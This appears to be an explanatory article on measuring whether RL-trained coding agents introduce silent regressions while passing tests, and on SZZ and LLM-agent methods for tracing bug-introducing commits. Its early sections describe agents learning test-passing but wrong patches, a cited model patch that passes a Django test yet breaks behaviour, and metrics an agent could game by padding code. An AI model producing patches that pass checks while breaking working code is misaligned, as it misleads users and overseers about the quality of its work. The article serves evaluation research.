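# Measuring whether reinforcement-learning-trained coding agents introduce regressions while passing tests

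## How coding agents are trained and scored with tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, edits them and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task, such as fixing a reported bug. Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. For software tasks, the reward usually comes from tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check the result. Most of the scores that developers use to compare agents also come from tests.

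A regression occurs when a change to a program breaks behaviour that was previously correct. Many regressions are noticed because they make a test fail. A silent regression is one that no test run at the time detects. Because agents learn from tests, and tests miss some regressions, a rising test score does not show whether an agent has improved at programming in general or only at the part that tests check.

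### Repositories, commits and test suites

A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them, each recorded as a commit. On GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, users report bugs and request features in tickets called issues. To resolve an issue, someone proposes one or more commits as a pull request (PR), which the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Most serious projects also keep a test suite, a collection of tests stored with the code, which developers rerun after a change to check whether it broke anything that used to work.

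In an invented example, a small Python library has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into a date. It accepts "2026-03-05", "05/03/2026" and "5 March 2026". The test suite covers the first two formats but not the third. A user opens an issue reporting that the function raises an error on "2026-03-05 14:30" and asking for it to ignore the time. A maintainer submits a PR that strips a clock time from the end of the text and adds a test for the new case, and the project merges it.

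### From a task description to a patch

An agent working on the same issue starts with the user's report and a copy of the repository. A language model only produces text, so developers wrap it in a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that runs its commands and returns the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early interface of this kind that let a model move around a repository, edit files and run tests. Later scaffolds vary widely in their tools, and some offer little more than a command line.

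The loop is much the same in all of them. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an openly published recipe for training coding agents, sorts the available actions into navigating, editing and executing. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and one action, the scaffold runs the action, and the output, such as a file's contents or an error message, is added to the history that the model receives at the next turn. For the date issue, an agent might search for `parse_date`, open the file, reproduce the error, change a line and run the existing tests. The loop ends when the agent submits or reaches its limit, which is 150 turns in SWE-Master. The scaffold then compares the files with their original state and saves the difference as a patch. The usual test-based grading evaluates only this patch.

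### How a past fix becomes a task

Writing thousands of realistic tasks by hand would be slow, so Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from existing pull requests (PRs). A merged PR that fixed an issue already provides a problem, a solution and some tests. The team collected 93,139 PRs from 12 popular Python projects and kept 11,407 candidates that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files.

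For each candidate they went back to the base commit, the state of the repository just before the PR. They split the PR's changes by file name into a test patch, which holds the changes to tests, and a gold patch, which holds everything else and serves as the reference fix. Then they applied the test patch and ran the tests twice, once without the gold patch and once with it. Comparing the two runs sorts the tests:

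- A fail-to-pass test fails before the reference fix and passes after it. It checks the requested behaviour.
- A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the reference fix. It checks existing behaviour.

Grading excludes tests that fail after the reference fix. The procedure discards a candidate task if it has no fail-to-pass test, if the software does not install, or if the tests call a function that the reference fix introduces, since no agent could guess its name. This leaves 2,294 tasks.

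In the date example, the maintainer's new test on "2026-03-05 14:30" is the fail-to-pass test, and the old tests of the hyphen and slash formats are pass-to-pass tests. Real tasks can be nearly as small. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one such task as an example of a good one. In it, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the added test checks that input.

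To grade an agent, the benchmark restores the base commit, applies the test patch and the agent's patch, and runs the tests. A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. According to OpenAI's description, the agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests that will grade it. In practice, the repository normally still contains the project's older tests, so the agent can often run many of the pass-to-pass tests, but it doesn't have the new material in the test patch.

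This design has spread widely. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists benchmarks based on it for Java and other languages, for issues that involve images, and for building whole features. Individual benchmarks go out of favour quickly, but the two kinds of test and the rule that all of them must pass have remained. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500-task subset it had helped create, partly because models had seen the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after judging about 30% of the tasks there to be broken.

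### Learning from test results

The same method also produces training environments, in far larger numbers. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, each with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 environments from over 52,000 repositories. They had an agent write a grading script for each PR, and accepted the script if it failed on the buggy code, passed on the fixed code and executed the program instead of searching its text. This rule does not require the script to check existing behaviour, although a script that runs a project's whole test file will usually include some such checks.

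SWE-Master is a simple example of the training loop. Song and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded successful attempts by stronger models. The RL stage then repeats four steps.

1. **Attempt.** The current model makes four separate attempts at each of 32 tasks. Its choices involve some randomness, so the attempts differ.
2. **Reward.** The tests run on each resulting patch. The reward is 1 if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass, and 0 otherwise. Fixing the bug while breaking one pass-to-pass test earns the same as doing nothing.
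3. **Compare.** Each attempt's reward is set against the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. With G attempts, the difference, known as the advantage, is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other attempts' rewards) / (G − 1).
4. **Update.** The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the text it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the text in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go.

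Song and colleagues make one exception to the all-or-nothing rule. If an attempt runs out of turns or tokens before the agent submits anything, they grade the files as they stand and give half the reward if the code passes. They do this because early in training about a fifth of the attempts ended this way, often because the agent kept testing a patch that already worked.

Other laboratories vary the details. *GLM-5* subtracts the average reward of the whole group, and Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give partial credit for requested behaviour but none if a pass-to-pass test fails. All three compare attempts within a group, so if every attempt at a task earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. If the reward is pass-or-fail and each attempt passes with probability q, this happens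 in a group of G attempts with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. Mehta and colleagues calculate that when a model solves a task one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight attempts give no learning signal. Developers therefore prefer tasks of medium difficulty, and Song and colleagues kept those that their trial runs sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

Here is how the loop would treat four attempts at the date issue.

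| What the patch does | Date with a time (fail-to-pass) | Hyphen and slash formats (pass-to-pass) | "5 March 2026" (no test) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips a clock time from the end of the text | passes | pass | works | 1 | +2/3 |
| Keeps only the text before the first space | passes | pass | broken | 1 | +2/3 |
| Replaces the function with a reader for hyphenated dates only | passes | slash format fails | broken | 0 | −2/3 |
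| Rewords the error message | fails | pass | works | 0 | −2/3 |

The patch that keeps only the text before the first space is a single line, `text = text.split(" ")[0]`. It turns "2026-03-05 14:30" into "2026-03-05", as the user wanted. But it also turns "5 March 2026" into "5", so the function now raises an error on that date. This is a silent regression. Program repair researchers call this a plausible patch because it passes the given test suite, whether or not it is correct. Training gives it the same reward as the correct fix. Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, training also reinforces the harmful line as much as the sensible searching and testing that came before it.

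The patch with the hyphen-only reader also breaks the written-out month, but it fails the slash test, so training discourages it. A binary test reward therefore penalizes the regressions that the pass-to-pass tests detect and is unaffected by the rest.

### What a test score leaves open

Song and colleagues report that RL raised their model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%, or about 18 more tasks out of 500. They had aligned the training reward with the benchmark's scoring rule, so the gain on tasks the model had not practised is evidence that it learned what it was trained to do. But the resolve rate does not show whether the trained model broke untested behaviour more or less often than before.

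Even if an agent cannot read the tests, it can learn, over thousands of attempts, habits that earn reward on tests of that kind. It therefore helps to reserve the term "held-out test" for a test that the agent cannot see and that affects neither its reward nor the choice of its patch.

In the original SWE-bench, the average codebase has 438,000 lines of non-test code, and the average task runs about 121 tests, of which 9 are fail-to-pass. A few very large suites pull those averages up. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, and three in five tasks have exactly one fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues run only the test files that the original PR edited, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that has analysed the benchmark, describes the pass-to-pass tests as "a selection" from the repository's suite. A regression can therefore go undetected because the test that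 would catch it is in a file the benchmark doesn't run. Running the full suite would fix that, but it wouldn't help when no such test exists, as with "5 March 2026".

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) writes that unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly robust, but cover "only a thin layer of intent". When a wrong patch passes, the reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. The team also argues that optimisation widens the gap between what the tests check and what people want, because a model under training learns to exploit it. For regressions, this remains a prediction. A model might equally learn careful habits from its pass-to-pass tests that carry over to behaviour no test covers, and finding out which effect is larger requires a measurement outside the reward.

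Cases like the date parser occur in real code. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, examined patches for an issue in Django, a web framework, where a wrapper around an output stream had a `flush()` method that did nothing. (Flushing forces out text waiting in a buffer.) The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. A patch from the model Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the wrapper's `write()` method but left `flush()` doing nothing. The patch passed this test because the writes alone now flush the underlying stream, and it also passed every other official check that Gao had selected.

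Gao then tried an output object that can write but has no flush method. The original code and the official fix both accepted such objects, but with the model's patch, writing to one raised an error. Another model, Devstral, repaired `flush()` properly, yet both patches got the same result on the official test, so the test did not distinguish the proper repair from the one that caused a regression. This is a single patch for a single issue, so it doesn't show how common such regressions are.

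## What counts as a regression

A regression is an input for which the parent commit gives the right result and the child commit gives the wrong one because of the change between them. For an agent's patch, the parent is the base commit and the child is the same code with the patch applied. A test checks only a few inputs, and if one goes from passing to failing, that is evidence of a regression, but the failure can have other explanations.

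*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010), an early formal treatment, describes a bug fix by two sets of inputs. The fix's coverage is the set of bug-triggering inputs that the program now handles correctly. Its disruption is the set of other inputs on which the fixed program gives a wrong result. Taken literally, disruption includes inputs that the program already got wrong because of an unrelated bug, so a definition of regression has to add that the program handled the input correctly before the change. Nobody has a list of correct results for every input to a real program, so anyone who measures regressions has to use a substitute. Gu and colleagues use the project's test suite and the old program's behaviour.

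### Near neighbours

Several other problems can be mistaken for regressions. For variations on the `parse_date` example, the table shows what an investigator would find by rerunning both commits today in the same environment.

| Case | Example | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | The patch cuts the text at the first space, and "5 March 2026" stops working | right | wrong |
| Incomplete fix | The patch removes "14:30" but not "2:30 PM" | wrong | wrong |
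| Old bug, newly noticed | Someone writes the first test for dates before 1900, which never worked | wrong | wrong |
| Intended change | The maintainers decide to reject "05/03/2026" as ambiguous | right by the old rule | right by the new rule |
| Flaky test | A test involving today's date sometimes fails around midnight | varies | varies |
| Outside break | A library that the parser uses drops support for month names | wrong | wrong |

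Attempts to fix a single bug can produce both an incomplete fix and a regression. Gu and colleagues describe an example in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter that lacked support for a special method that should run when a program calls an undefined method. The first fix missed one kind of call. The second handled that call but failed the regression tests, and only the third worked. Gu and colleagues also surveyed the Apache projects' bug database and found that bad fixes and duplicate reports of them made up 9% of all bugs. That figure includes both incomplete fixes and regressions, so it isn't a regression rate.

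*Change Impact Graphs* points out that a change can also make failures appear in code that nobody touched. Suppose a commit switches the project's calendar page from a different function to `parse_date`, and dates before 1900 now fail on the page. The faulty line is years old, but the page used to work and the switch broke it, so this is a regression. A new test that calls `parse_date` directly with an 1850 date would fail both before and after the switch, so it would not reveal a regression.

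An investigator can rule out flaky tests and failures caused by outside changes by running both commits several times in one frozen environment. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) count a regression whenever a test passed before an agent's submission and fails after it. That rule is reasonable in their benchmark because they fix the versions of all dependencies, keep the environment offline, and use a sequence of tasks only if the developers' patches pass every hidden test at every stage. This last check also removes tests that an intended change would break. Without such precautions, the rule can produce false results. OpenAI found that faulty environments in the original SWE-bench could make tests fail regardless of the patch.

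SWE-bench allows for intended changes by leaving out the tests that the reference fix breaks. This is sensible when the maintainers meant to change the behaviour. But if they broke it by accident, the benchmark does not penalise an agent that makes the same mistake.

### Bugs that no commit introduced

When an outside change breaks the code, no commit in the project caused the bug. *How Bugs Are Born* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these extrinsic bugs, which come from something the repository does not record, such as a new requirement or an update to an external service, from intrinsic bugs, which come from a recorded change to the code. In one of its examples, the search engine ElasticSearch downloaded plugins from GitHub through GitHub's API. About seven months after developers wrote that code, GitHub changed the API and the downloads failed. The fix edited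 lines that had been correct when they were written. The SZZ algorithms, which trace the lines edited in a fix back to earlier commits, would wrongly identify one of those commits as the source of the bug.

To decide whether any commit introduced a bug, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues imagine a perfect test that can run on any past version of the software. The test fails on a version if and only if the bug is present under the requirements and dependencies that applied to that version.

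1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, and make sure that the fix was complete.
2. Run the perfect test on earlier and earlier versions to find where the unbroken run of failures leading up to the fix began. The commit at that point is the first-failing change.
3. Ask why the test started to fail there. If the commit's code was wrong by the standards of the time, that commit introduced the bug. If a requirement or dependency had changed instead, no commit did.

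In the ElasticSearch case, the first failing change is the next commit after GitHub's update, and that commit could be a documentation fix.

Perfect tests rarely exist, partly because old versions may no longer build. So the researchers used bug reports, code reviews and project history to reason about what such a test would do for 116 bugs. In Nova, part of the cloud platform OpenStack, they judged that 12 of 57 bugs (21%) had no introducing commit. In ElasticSearch it was 5 of 59 (9%). They could not classify another 16 bugs, so the share across both projects could be from 15% to 28%, assuming all their other judgements are right. Some misjudgements are likely, because the researchers were not developers on either project.

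An intrinsic bug isn't necessarily a regression either. If `parse_date` had misread leap days from its first version, the commit that added it would have introduced a bug without breaking anything that had worked. A study that counts every bug-introducing commit as a regression will overcount. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues quote a broader definition of "regression bug" that covers any feature that stops working "after a certain event", which would include GitHub's update. The narrower definition suits coding agents better, because the aim is to measure the damage their patches do.

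### Hard cases

All of this assumes that people agree on the right result, S(x). Sometimes they don't.

**Undocumented behaviour.** Suppose a patch rewords the error message from `parse_date`, and another program relies on finding the words "invalid date" in the old message. No documentation promised that wording, but Linux kernel developers still side with the user in such cases. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* counts it as a regression if something that ran fine on one version "works worse or not at all" on a newer one with a similar configuration. In *Handling regressions*, from the same documentation, the project's founder, Linus Torvalds, explains that people should be able to update without fear of losing "something they relied on". That guide also keeps theoretical regressions that users are unlikely to meet off the project's tracking list. This rule is workable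 for a project whose users complain when something breaks. An agent benchmark has no such users, so its designers must either find and run programs that depend on the code or accept that they will miss these cases.

A patch that makes `parse_date` fifty times slower but leaves every output correct is still a regression under the kernel's "works worse" definition, though kernel developers allow more time to fix a mild performance regression than a severe fault. To count slowdowns in an evaluation, S(x) has to include a time limit, such as twice the parent's running time on the same machine. Ordinary tests seldom check such limits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 agent-written fixes for performance problems and found that only 7% touched a file whose name marked it as benchmark or performance code. If agents rarely edit such files even when fixing performance problems, a slowdown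 caused by an ordinary bug fix will probably go undetected.

Removing the slash format is an intended change if the maintainers asked for it, but a regression if the agent did it to make the task easier. The code may be identical in both cases, so the investigator has to check the request. Under the kernel's stricter standard, both removals are regressions if a user relied on the feature.

Test-based grading can also miss deletions. Many projects skip an optional feature's tests when the feature is missing. The grading code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* counts a skipped pass-to-pass test as maintained, so a patch that deleted such a feature could get credit for keeping it.

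### Four outcomes of a patch

Gu and colleagues' two sets suggest judging any patch separately on whether it delivers the requested behaviour and whether it keeps the existing behaviour. The four patches from the training example cover three of the four possible combinations. A fifth patch, which returns an empty value whenever the function can't read a date, covers the last by failing on both counts. The user still doesn't get a date, and programs that relied on the error no longer receive it.

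| | Existing behaviour kept | Existing behaviour broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Requested behaviour delivered** | Strips a clock time from the end of the text | Keeps only the text before the first space; reads hyphenated dates only |
| **Requested behaviour not delivered** | Rewords the error message (if no program relies on it) | Returns an empty value instead of an error |

The patch that keeps only the text before the first space would move to the top left cell, next to the real fix, if we judged patches by the project's tests alone.

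In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) reported that none of 235 patches fell in the top right cell, which holds patches that are both "resolved" and regressed. Their tool, also called TDAD, maps source files to the tests that depend on them, so that an agent can look up which tests its change puts at risk and run them before submitting. The patches came from three runs of Qwen3-Coder 30B on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified: one with a default prompt, one with added instructions to write tests first, and one that also gave the agent the map. Alonso and colleagues concluded that, for this model, correct fixes and regressions largely occur in separate patches.

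This result probably follows from the definition of "resolved". Their paper defines it by the fail-to-pass tests alone, so a resolved patch could still break something. But they graded the patches with SWE-bench's own code, which labels a task resolved only if the pass-to-pass tests pass too. If they used that label, they would find zero resolved patches that broke a pass-to-pass test, whatever the model.

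Their totals make this explanation more likely. With the default prompt, 31 of 86 patches resolved the issue and 26 broke at least one test. If fixing and breaking were unrelated, about 9 patches would have done both. The same calculation gives about 30 across the three configurations. The real overlap should be somewhat smaller, since a patch that stops the code from loading fails both kinds of test, but zero would still be surprising. Alonso and colleagues published their logs, so anyone can settle the question by counting the patches that pass all the fail-to-pass tests and fail at least one pass-to-pass test.

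*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also provides direct evidence that such patches exist. In the experiment it describes, a repair system had access to the reference tests for the requested fix. Some of its patches passed those tests but failed regression tests it did not have access to.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that need edits in several places, merges the outcomes differently. It sorts 396 repairs by the agent Qwen Code into 125 with a positive result, 230 with no change and 41 that introduced regressions. Each repair gets only one label, so the totals can't show how many repairs fixed something and broke something else.

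### Counting regressions

Suppose an agent submits N patches. For patch i, let nᵢ be the number of pass-to-pass tests, bᵢ the number of those that it breaks, rᵢ the number of distinct regressions and Lᵢ the number of changed lines. Three measures are in reach:

- The share of patches with any regression is the number of patches with bᵢ ≥ 1, divided by N.
- The share of tests broken is Σbᵢ / Σnᵢ.
- The number of regressions per changed line is Σrᵢ / ΣLᵢ.

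The number of distinct regressions differs from the number of broken tests because one mistake can break many tests. A failed import, for instance, can break every test in a file. When grading is based on tests, all three measures also miss silent regressions.

The measures can rank agents differently. In this invented data set, agents A and B attempt the same five tasks, each with 100 pass-to-pass tests. All 40 tests that B breaks fail because of one mistake, while each test that A breaks fails because of a separate mistake.

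| Task | A: lines changed | A: tests broken | B: lines changed | B: tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **150** | **3** | **20** | **40** |

B causes regressions in a smaller share of its patches, 20% against A's 60%, but A breaks a smaller share of tests, 0.6% against B's 8%. A also has fewer regressions per 100 changed lines, 2 against B's 5, but only because it writes over seven times as much code for the same tasks. An agent could improve its score on that last measure by adding unnecessary code to its patches.

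No formula can settle whether a few large breaks are worse than many small ones. Gu and colleagues count one fix as better than another only if it handles at least the same bug-triggering inputs and introduces no wrong result that the other avoids. This rule leaves many pairs of fixes unranked. Any single number that ranks those pairs includes a judgement about which kind of break is worse.

The TDAD experiment shows the same conflict in real data.

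| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Map of tests at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches with any regression | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise the share of tests broken, which fell by 70% with the map, because it reflects how severe a regression is. But the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Two default-prompt patches, both to the astronomy library Astropy, account for 402 of the 562 broken tests. Without those two tasks, the agent breaks 1.81% of tests with the default prompt and 1.74% with the map, so almost all of the improvement comes from them. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests instead of 322 on one of these tasks and submitted nothing on the other. Avoiding a patch that breaks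 322 tests is a real benefit, but two tasks out of 100 are weak evidence that the map generally prevents regressions.

An empty patch introduces no regressions, and these measures exclude empty patches. Evaluators should therefore report how many tasks an agent attempted and how many it solved alongside any regression measure.

Evaluators can't infer an agent's regression rate from its pass rate. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of changes to a numerical computing framework, compared successive versions of OpenAI's Codex. The pass rate rose with each version, but the share of patches that broke an existing test rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in 5.5. These versions may differ in much more than their RL training, so the figures don't show what caused the changes.

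## Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

The measures so far count regressions that a test catches as soon as a patch arrives. Other regressions are discovered months later, when a user reports a bug and someone fixes it. To find out whether a coding agent's commit caused such a bug, an investigator has to work backwards from the fix. They can either read the version history and infer which commit added the faulty code, or take a test that exposes the bug and run it on older and older versions until it passes.

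### The SZZ procedure

In 2005, Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published SZZ, the best-known method for tracing a bug through a project's commit history. Its many variants are also called SZZ. The method assumes that the lines a fix removes contained the bug, so the commit that last changed those lines probably introduced it. Git's `git blame` command lists the last commit to change each line of a file.

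Suppose the date parser has this history. Commit 2 is the harmful one-line patch from the training example.

| Commit | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Adds `parse_date`, which reads all three date formats |
| 2 | Adds a comment and the line `text = text.split(" ")[0]`, which breaks "5 March 2026" |
| 3 | Rewords the comment |
| 4 | Adds an unrelated function further down the file |
| 5 | Replaces the comment and the faulty line with code that removes only a clock time |

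SZZ then takes four steps.

1. Find a fix. Researchers search bug trackers and commit messages for commits that repair a bug, and here they find commit 5. (If they mistake some other kind of commit for a fix, the remaining steps produce nonsense.)
2. Take the lines that the fix deleted or changed. Git records a changed line as one deletion and one addition, so the deletions cover both. Commit 5 deleted the comment and the `split` line.
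3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix. For this function, it gives:

```
commit 1   def parse_date(text):
commit 3       # ignore any clock time
commit 2       text = text.split(" ")[0]
commit 1       return try_formats(text)
```

4. Filter the candidates. The two deleted lines lead to commits 3 and 2. A version of SZZ that ignores comments drops commit 3 and correctly names commit 2. The original version also drops any commit made after someone reported the bug, since it can't have caused it.

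Suppose instead that commit 4 had renamed the variable `text` to `value` throughout the function. The program would behave as before, but commit 4 would now be the last commit to have changed the `split` line. SZZ would identify commit 4 as the source of the bug and would not examine commit 2. If a person wrote commit 2 and a coding agent did the renaming, a study that relied on SZZ would attribute the person's bug to the agent.

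### What the variants repair

Most later versions of SZZ try to remove commits like these, which did not introduce the bug, from the list. AG-SZZ ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting. MA-SZZ also ignores commits that make no source code changes of their own, such as merges of two lines of development and changes to file permissions. RA-SZZ, which works only on Java, adds a tool that detects refactoring, meaning changes to the structure of code that should not affect its behaviour. The tool would recognise the renaming in commit 4, and running `git blame` again from just before that commit would then lead to commit 2.

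Two other variants simply pick one candidate. L-SZZ picks the commit with the largest change, and R-SZZ picks the most recent.

To test these repairs, researchers need bug fixes where the commit that introduced the bug is known. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle*, found them through commit messages in which developers name that commit, such as "fixes a search bug introduced by 2508e12". They searched 24 million GitHub commits for such messages, checked the 4,585 matches by hand and kept 2,304. They then ran the variants on the 1,258 fixes written in programming languages the tools supported.

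They scored each variant on precision, the share of flagged commits that had introduced a bug, and recall, the share of bug-introducing commits that it flagged. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). In the first date-parser history, SZZ without a comment filter flags the one bug-introducing commit and one other, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

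| Variant | What it adds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments and formatting | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| MA-SZZ | Also ignores merges and similar commits | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the largest candidate | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| R-SZZ | Keeps only the latest candidate | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| RA-SZZ (81 Java fixes only) | Ignores refactoring | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

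The filters for comments, formatting and merges address real errors, but they made no improvement, so those errors are evidently not the ones that matter most. R-SZZ did much better, probably because it names only one commit and most fixes have a single true cause, so methods that name several commits will be wrong about some of them. RA-SZZ's low score comes from a small and different sample, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the other rows.

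These scores don't use the date of the bug report, because only 119 of the fixes had one. When Rosa and colleagues assumed the best case, that each of the other bugs was reported a minute after it was introduced, R-SZZ's F1 rose to 0.67. On the 119 fixes with real dates, using the date raised F1 only from 0.59 to 0.61.

R-SZZ's lead may not hold on other data sets either. Rosa and colleagues cite another team's test on 1,586 fixes that Mozilla's developers had annotated by hand. R-SZZ had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.39 in that test, compared with 0.58 and 0.47 for the original SZZ. One likely reason recall is lower here is that some of Mozilla's bugs have no introducing commit in the repository. A data set built from commit messages that name the introducing commit leaves such bugs out.

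The choice of software also matters. SZZ Unleashed, a public tool, had a precision of 0.09 on the same 1,258 fixes, partly because it listed dozens of commits for a few of them.

### Where blame cannot reach

Better filters can only help if the list of candidates includes the right commit. In *AgenticSZZ*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how often it does, using 2,102 fixes from the Linux kernel, other GitHub projects and the Apache Software Foundation's projects. Developers' records identify 2,272 bug-introducing commits for these fixes, and the researchers compared those commits with the output of `git blame`.

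| Position of the true bug-introducing commit | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the commits that blame lists | 57.2% |
| Earlier than the commits that blame lists | 10.3% |
| Between those commits and the fix | 17.7% |
| Nowhere to look, because the fix only adds lines | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

So on these data, even a perfect filter applied to blame's candidates would miss over 40% of the bug-introducing commits. The renaming example belongs in the second row. A bug belongs in the third row if, for instance, someone changes a configuration value that makes older code fail, and the fix edits that older code.

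Fixes that only add lines are a common problem because many bugs are omissions. If commit 5 had kept the `split` line and added a check above it that sends dates with month names to a different function, it would have deleted nothing, and SZZ would have had no line to trace. A fix can also delete lines that have nothing to do with the bug. Rosa and colleagues describe such a fix in a snake game, where a developer had lost an `else` branch while simplifying a chain of conditions. The fix restored the branch but also deleted two unrelated lines, which SZZ then traced.

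Blaming the code around the added lines finds more of the commits that introduced bugs, but it also flags many that didn't. In a test on 397 fixes in C, blaming the whole block that contained an added line raised recall from 0.60 to 0.73 but lowered precision from 0.35 to 0.06, because it flagged 4,575 commits, compared with 688 for MA-SZZ. Rosa and colleagues tried a narrower version that follows only the variables used in the added lines. It raised recall by only two points and lowered precision to 0.28.

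Blaming lines near the fix doesn't find the cause of a bug when that cause is in a different file. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi et al., 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. The fix edited a storage device's driver, but the bug came from a rewrite of event handling in a shared library four years earlier. Blaming the driver's lines leads to a commit that only replaced indirect function calls with direct ones.

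### Agents that search the history

A developer who saw that commit would realise that it only tidied the code, and would keep looking for the one that introduced the bug. In 2026, three research teams built language-model agents, which have confusingly similar names, to do the same.

AgentSZZ, by Lyu and colleagues, gives GPT-5-mini five search tools built on Git commands and up to 15 turns. The agent usually starts with `git blame`, but it can also search the whole repository for a name or trace the history of one function. In the storage driver case, it took ten turns to find the rewrite. It recognised the first commit as tidying, searched for the function that the driver called, and followed that function's older name back through the library to the rewrite.

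AgenticSZZ, by Shi and colleagues, collects up to 200 commits that changed the same files as the fix or the blamed commits. It links them in a graph by date and by shared files and functions. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 then works from a ranked list of 20 candidates, reads the code changes in up to three, and picks one as the commit that introduced the bug.

The simplest design is Simple-SZZ-Agent, from *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026). It gives the model the fix, every earlier commit to the files that the fix touched, and ordinary tools for searching and reading text. Risse and Böhme had started with a system called SZZ-Agent, in which the model read old versions of a file and judged whether the bug was already there, halving the range of commits each time. They found that the halving was unnecessary.

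The agent finds the commit that introduced a bug by turning the fix into a short search pattern, typically about 21 characters long. One Linux fix replaced a call to `fsleep()`, a function that pauses the program, because the code ran in a context where pausing isn't allowed. The agent searched the old commits for "fsleep" and found the one that had added the call. This also works for fixes that only add lines. When a fix added a missing check to a function, the agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that had created the function.

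All three teams tested their systems on fixes from the same sources, though Risse and Böhme sampled 200 fixes for Linux and 100 for the C projects. Each cell below gives precision, recall and F1. "Pooled" scores are calculated over all the fixes together, and "averaged" scores are the mean of the scores for individual fixes.

| Fixes from | Original SZZ (pooled) | AgentSZZ (pooled) | AgenticSZZ (pooled) | Original SZZ (averaged) | Simple-SZZ-Agent (averaged) |
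|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 0.45 / 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.81 |
| GitHub, C | 0.36 / 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| GitHub, Java | 0.29 / 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Apache | 0.25 / 0.44 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.65 |

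The pooled and averaged scores aren't comparable. If SZZ names 20 wrong commits for a single fix, its pooled precision falls a lot but its average precision falls only slightly, which is one reason the original algorithm looks better in its averaged column. The systems also use different models, so the table doesn't show which design is best. The Java row is noisy because it covers only about 75 fixes. When Lyu and colleagues switched off a component that saves money by shortening tool output, AgentSZZ's F1 on that row rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

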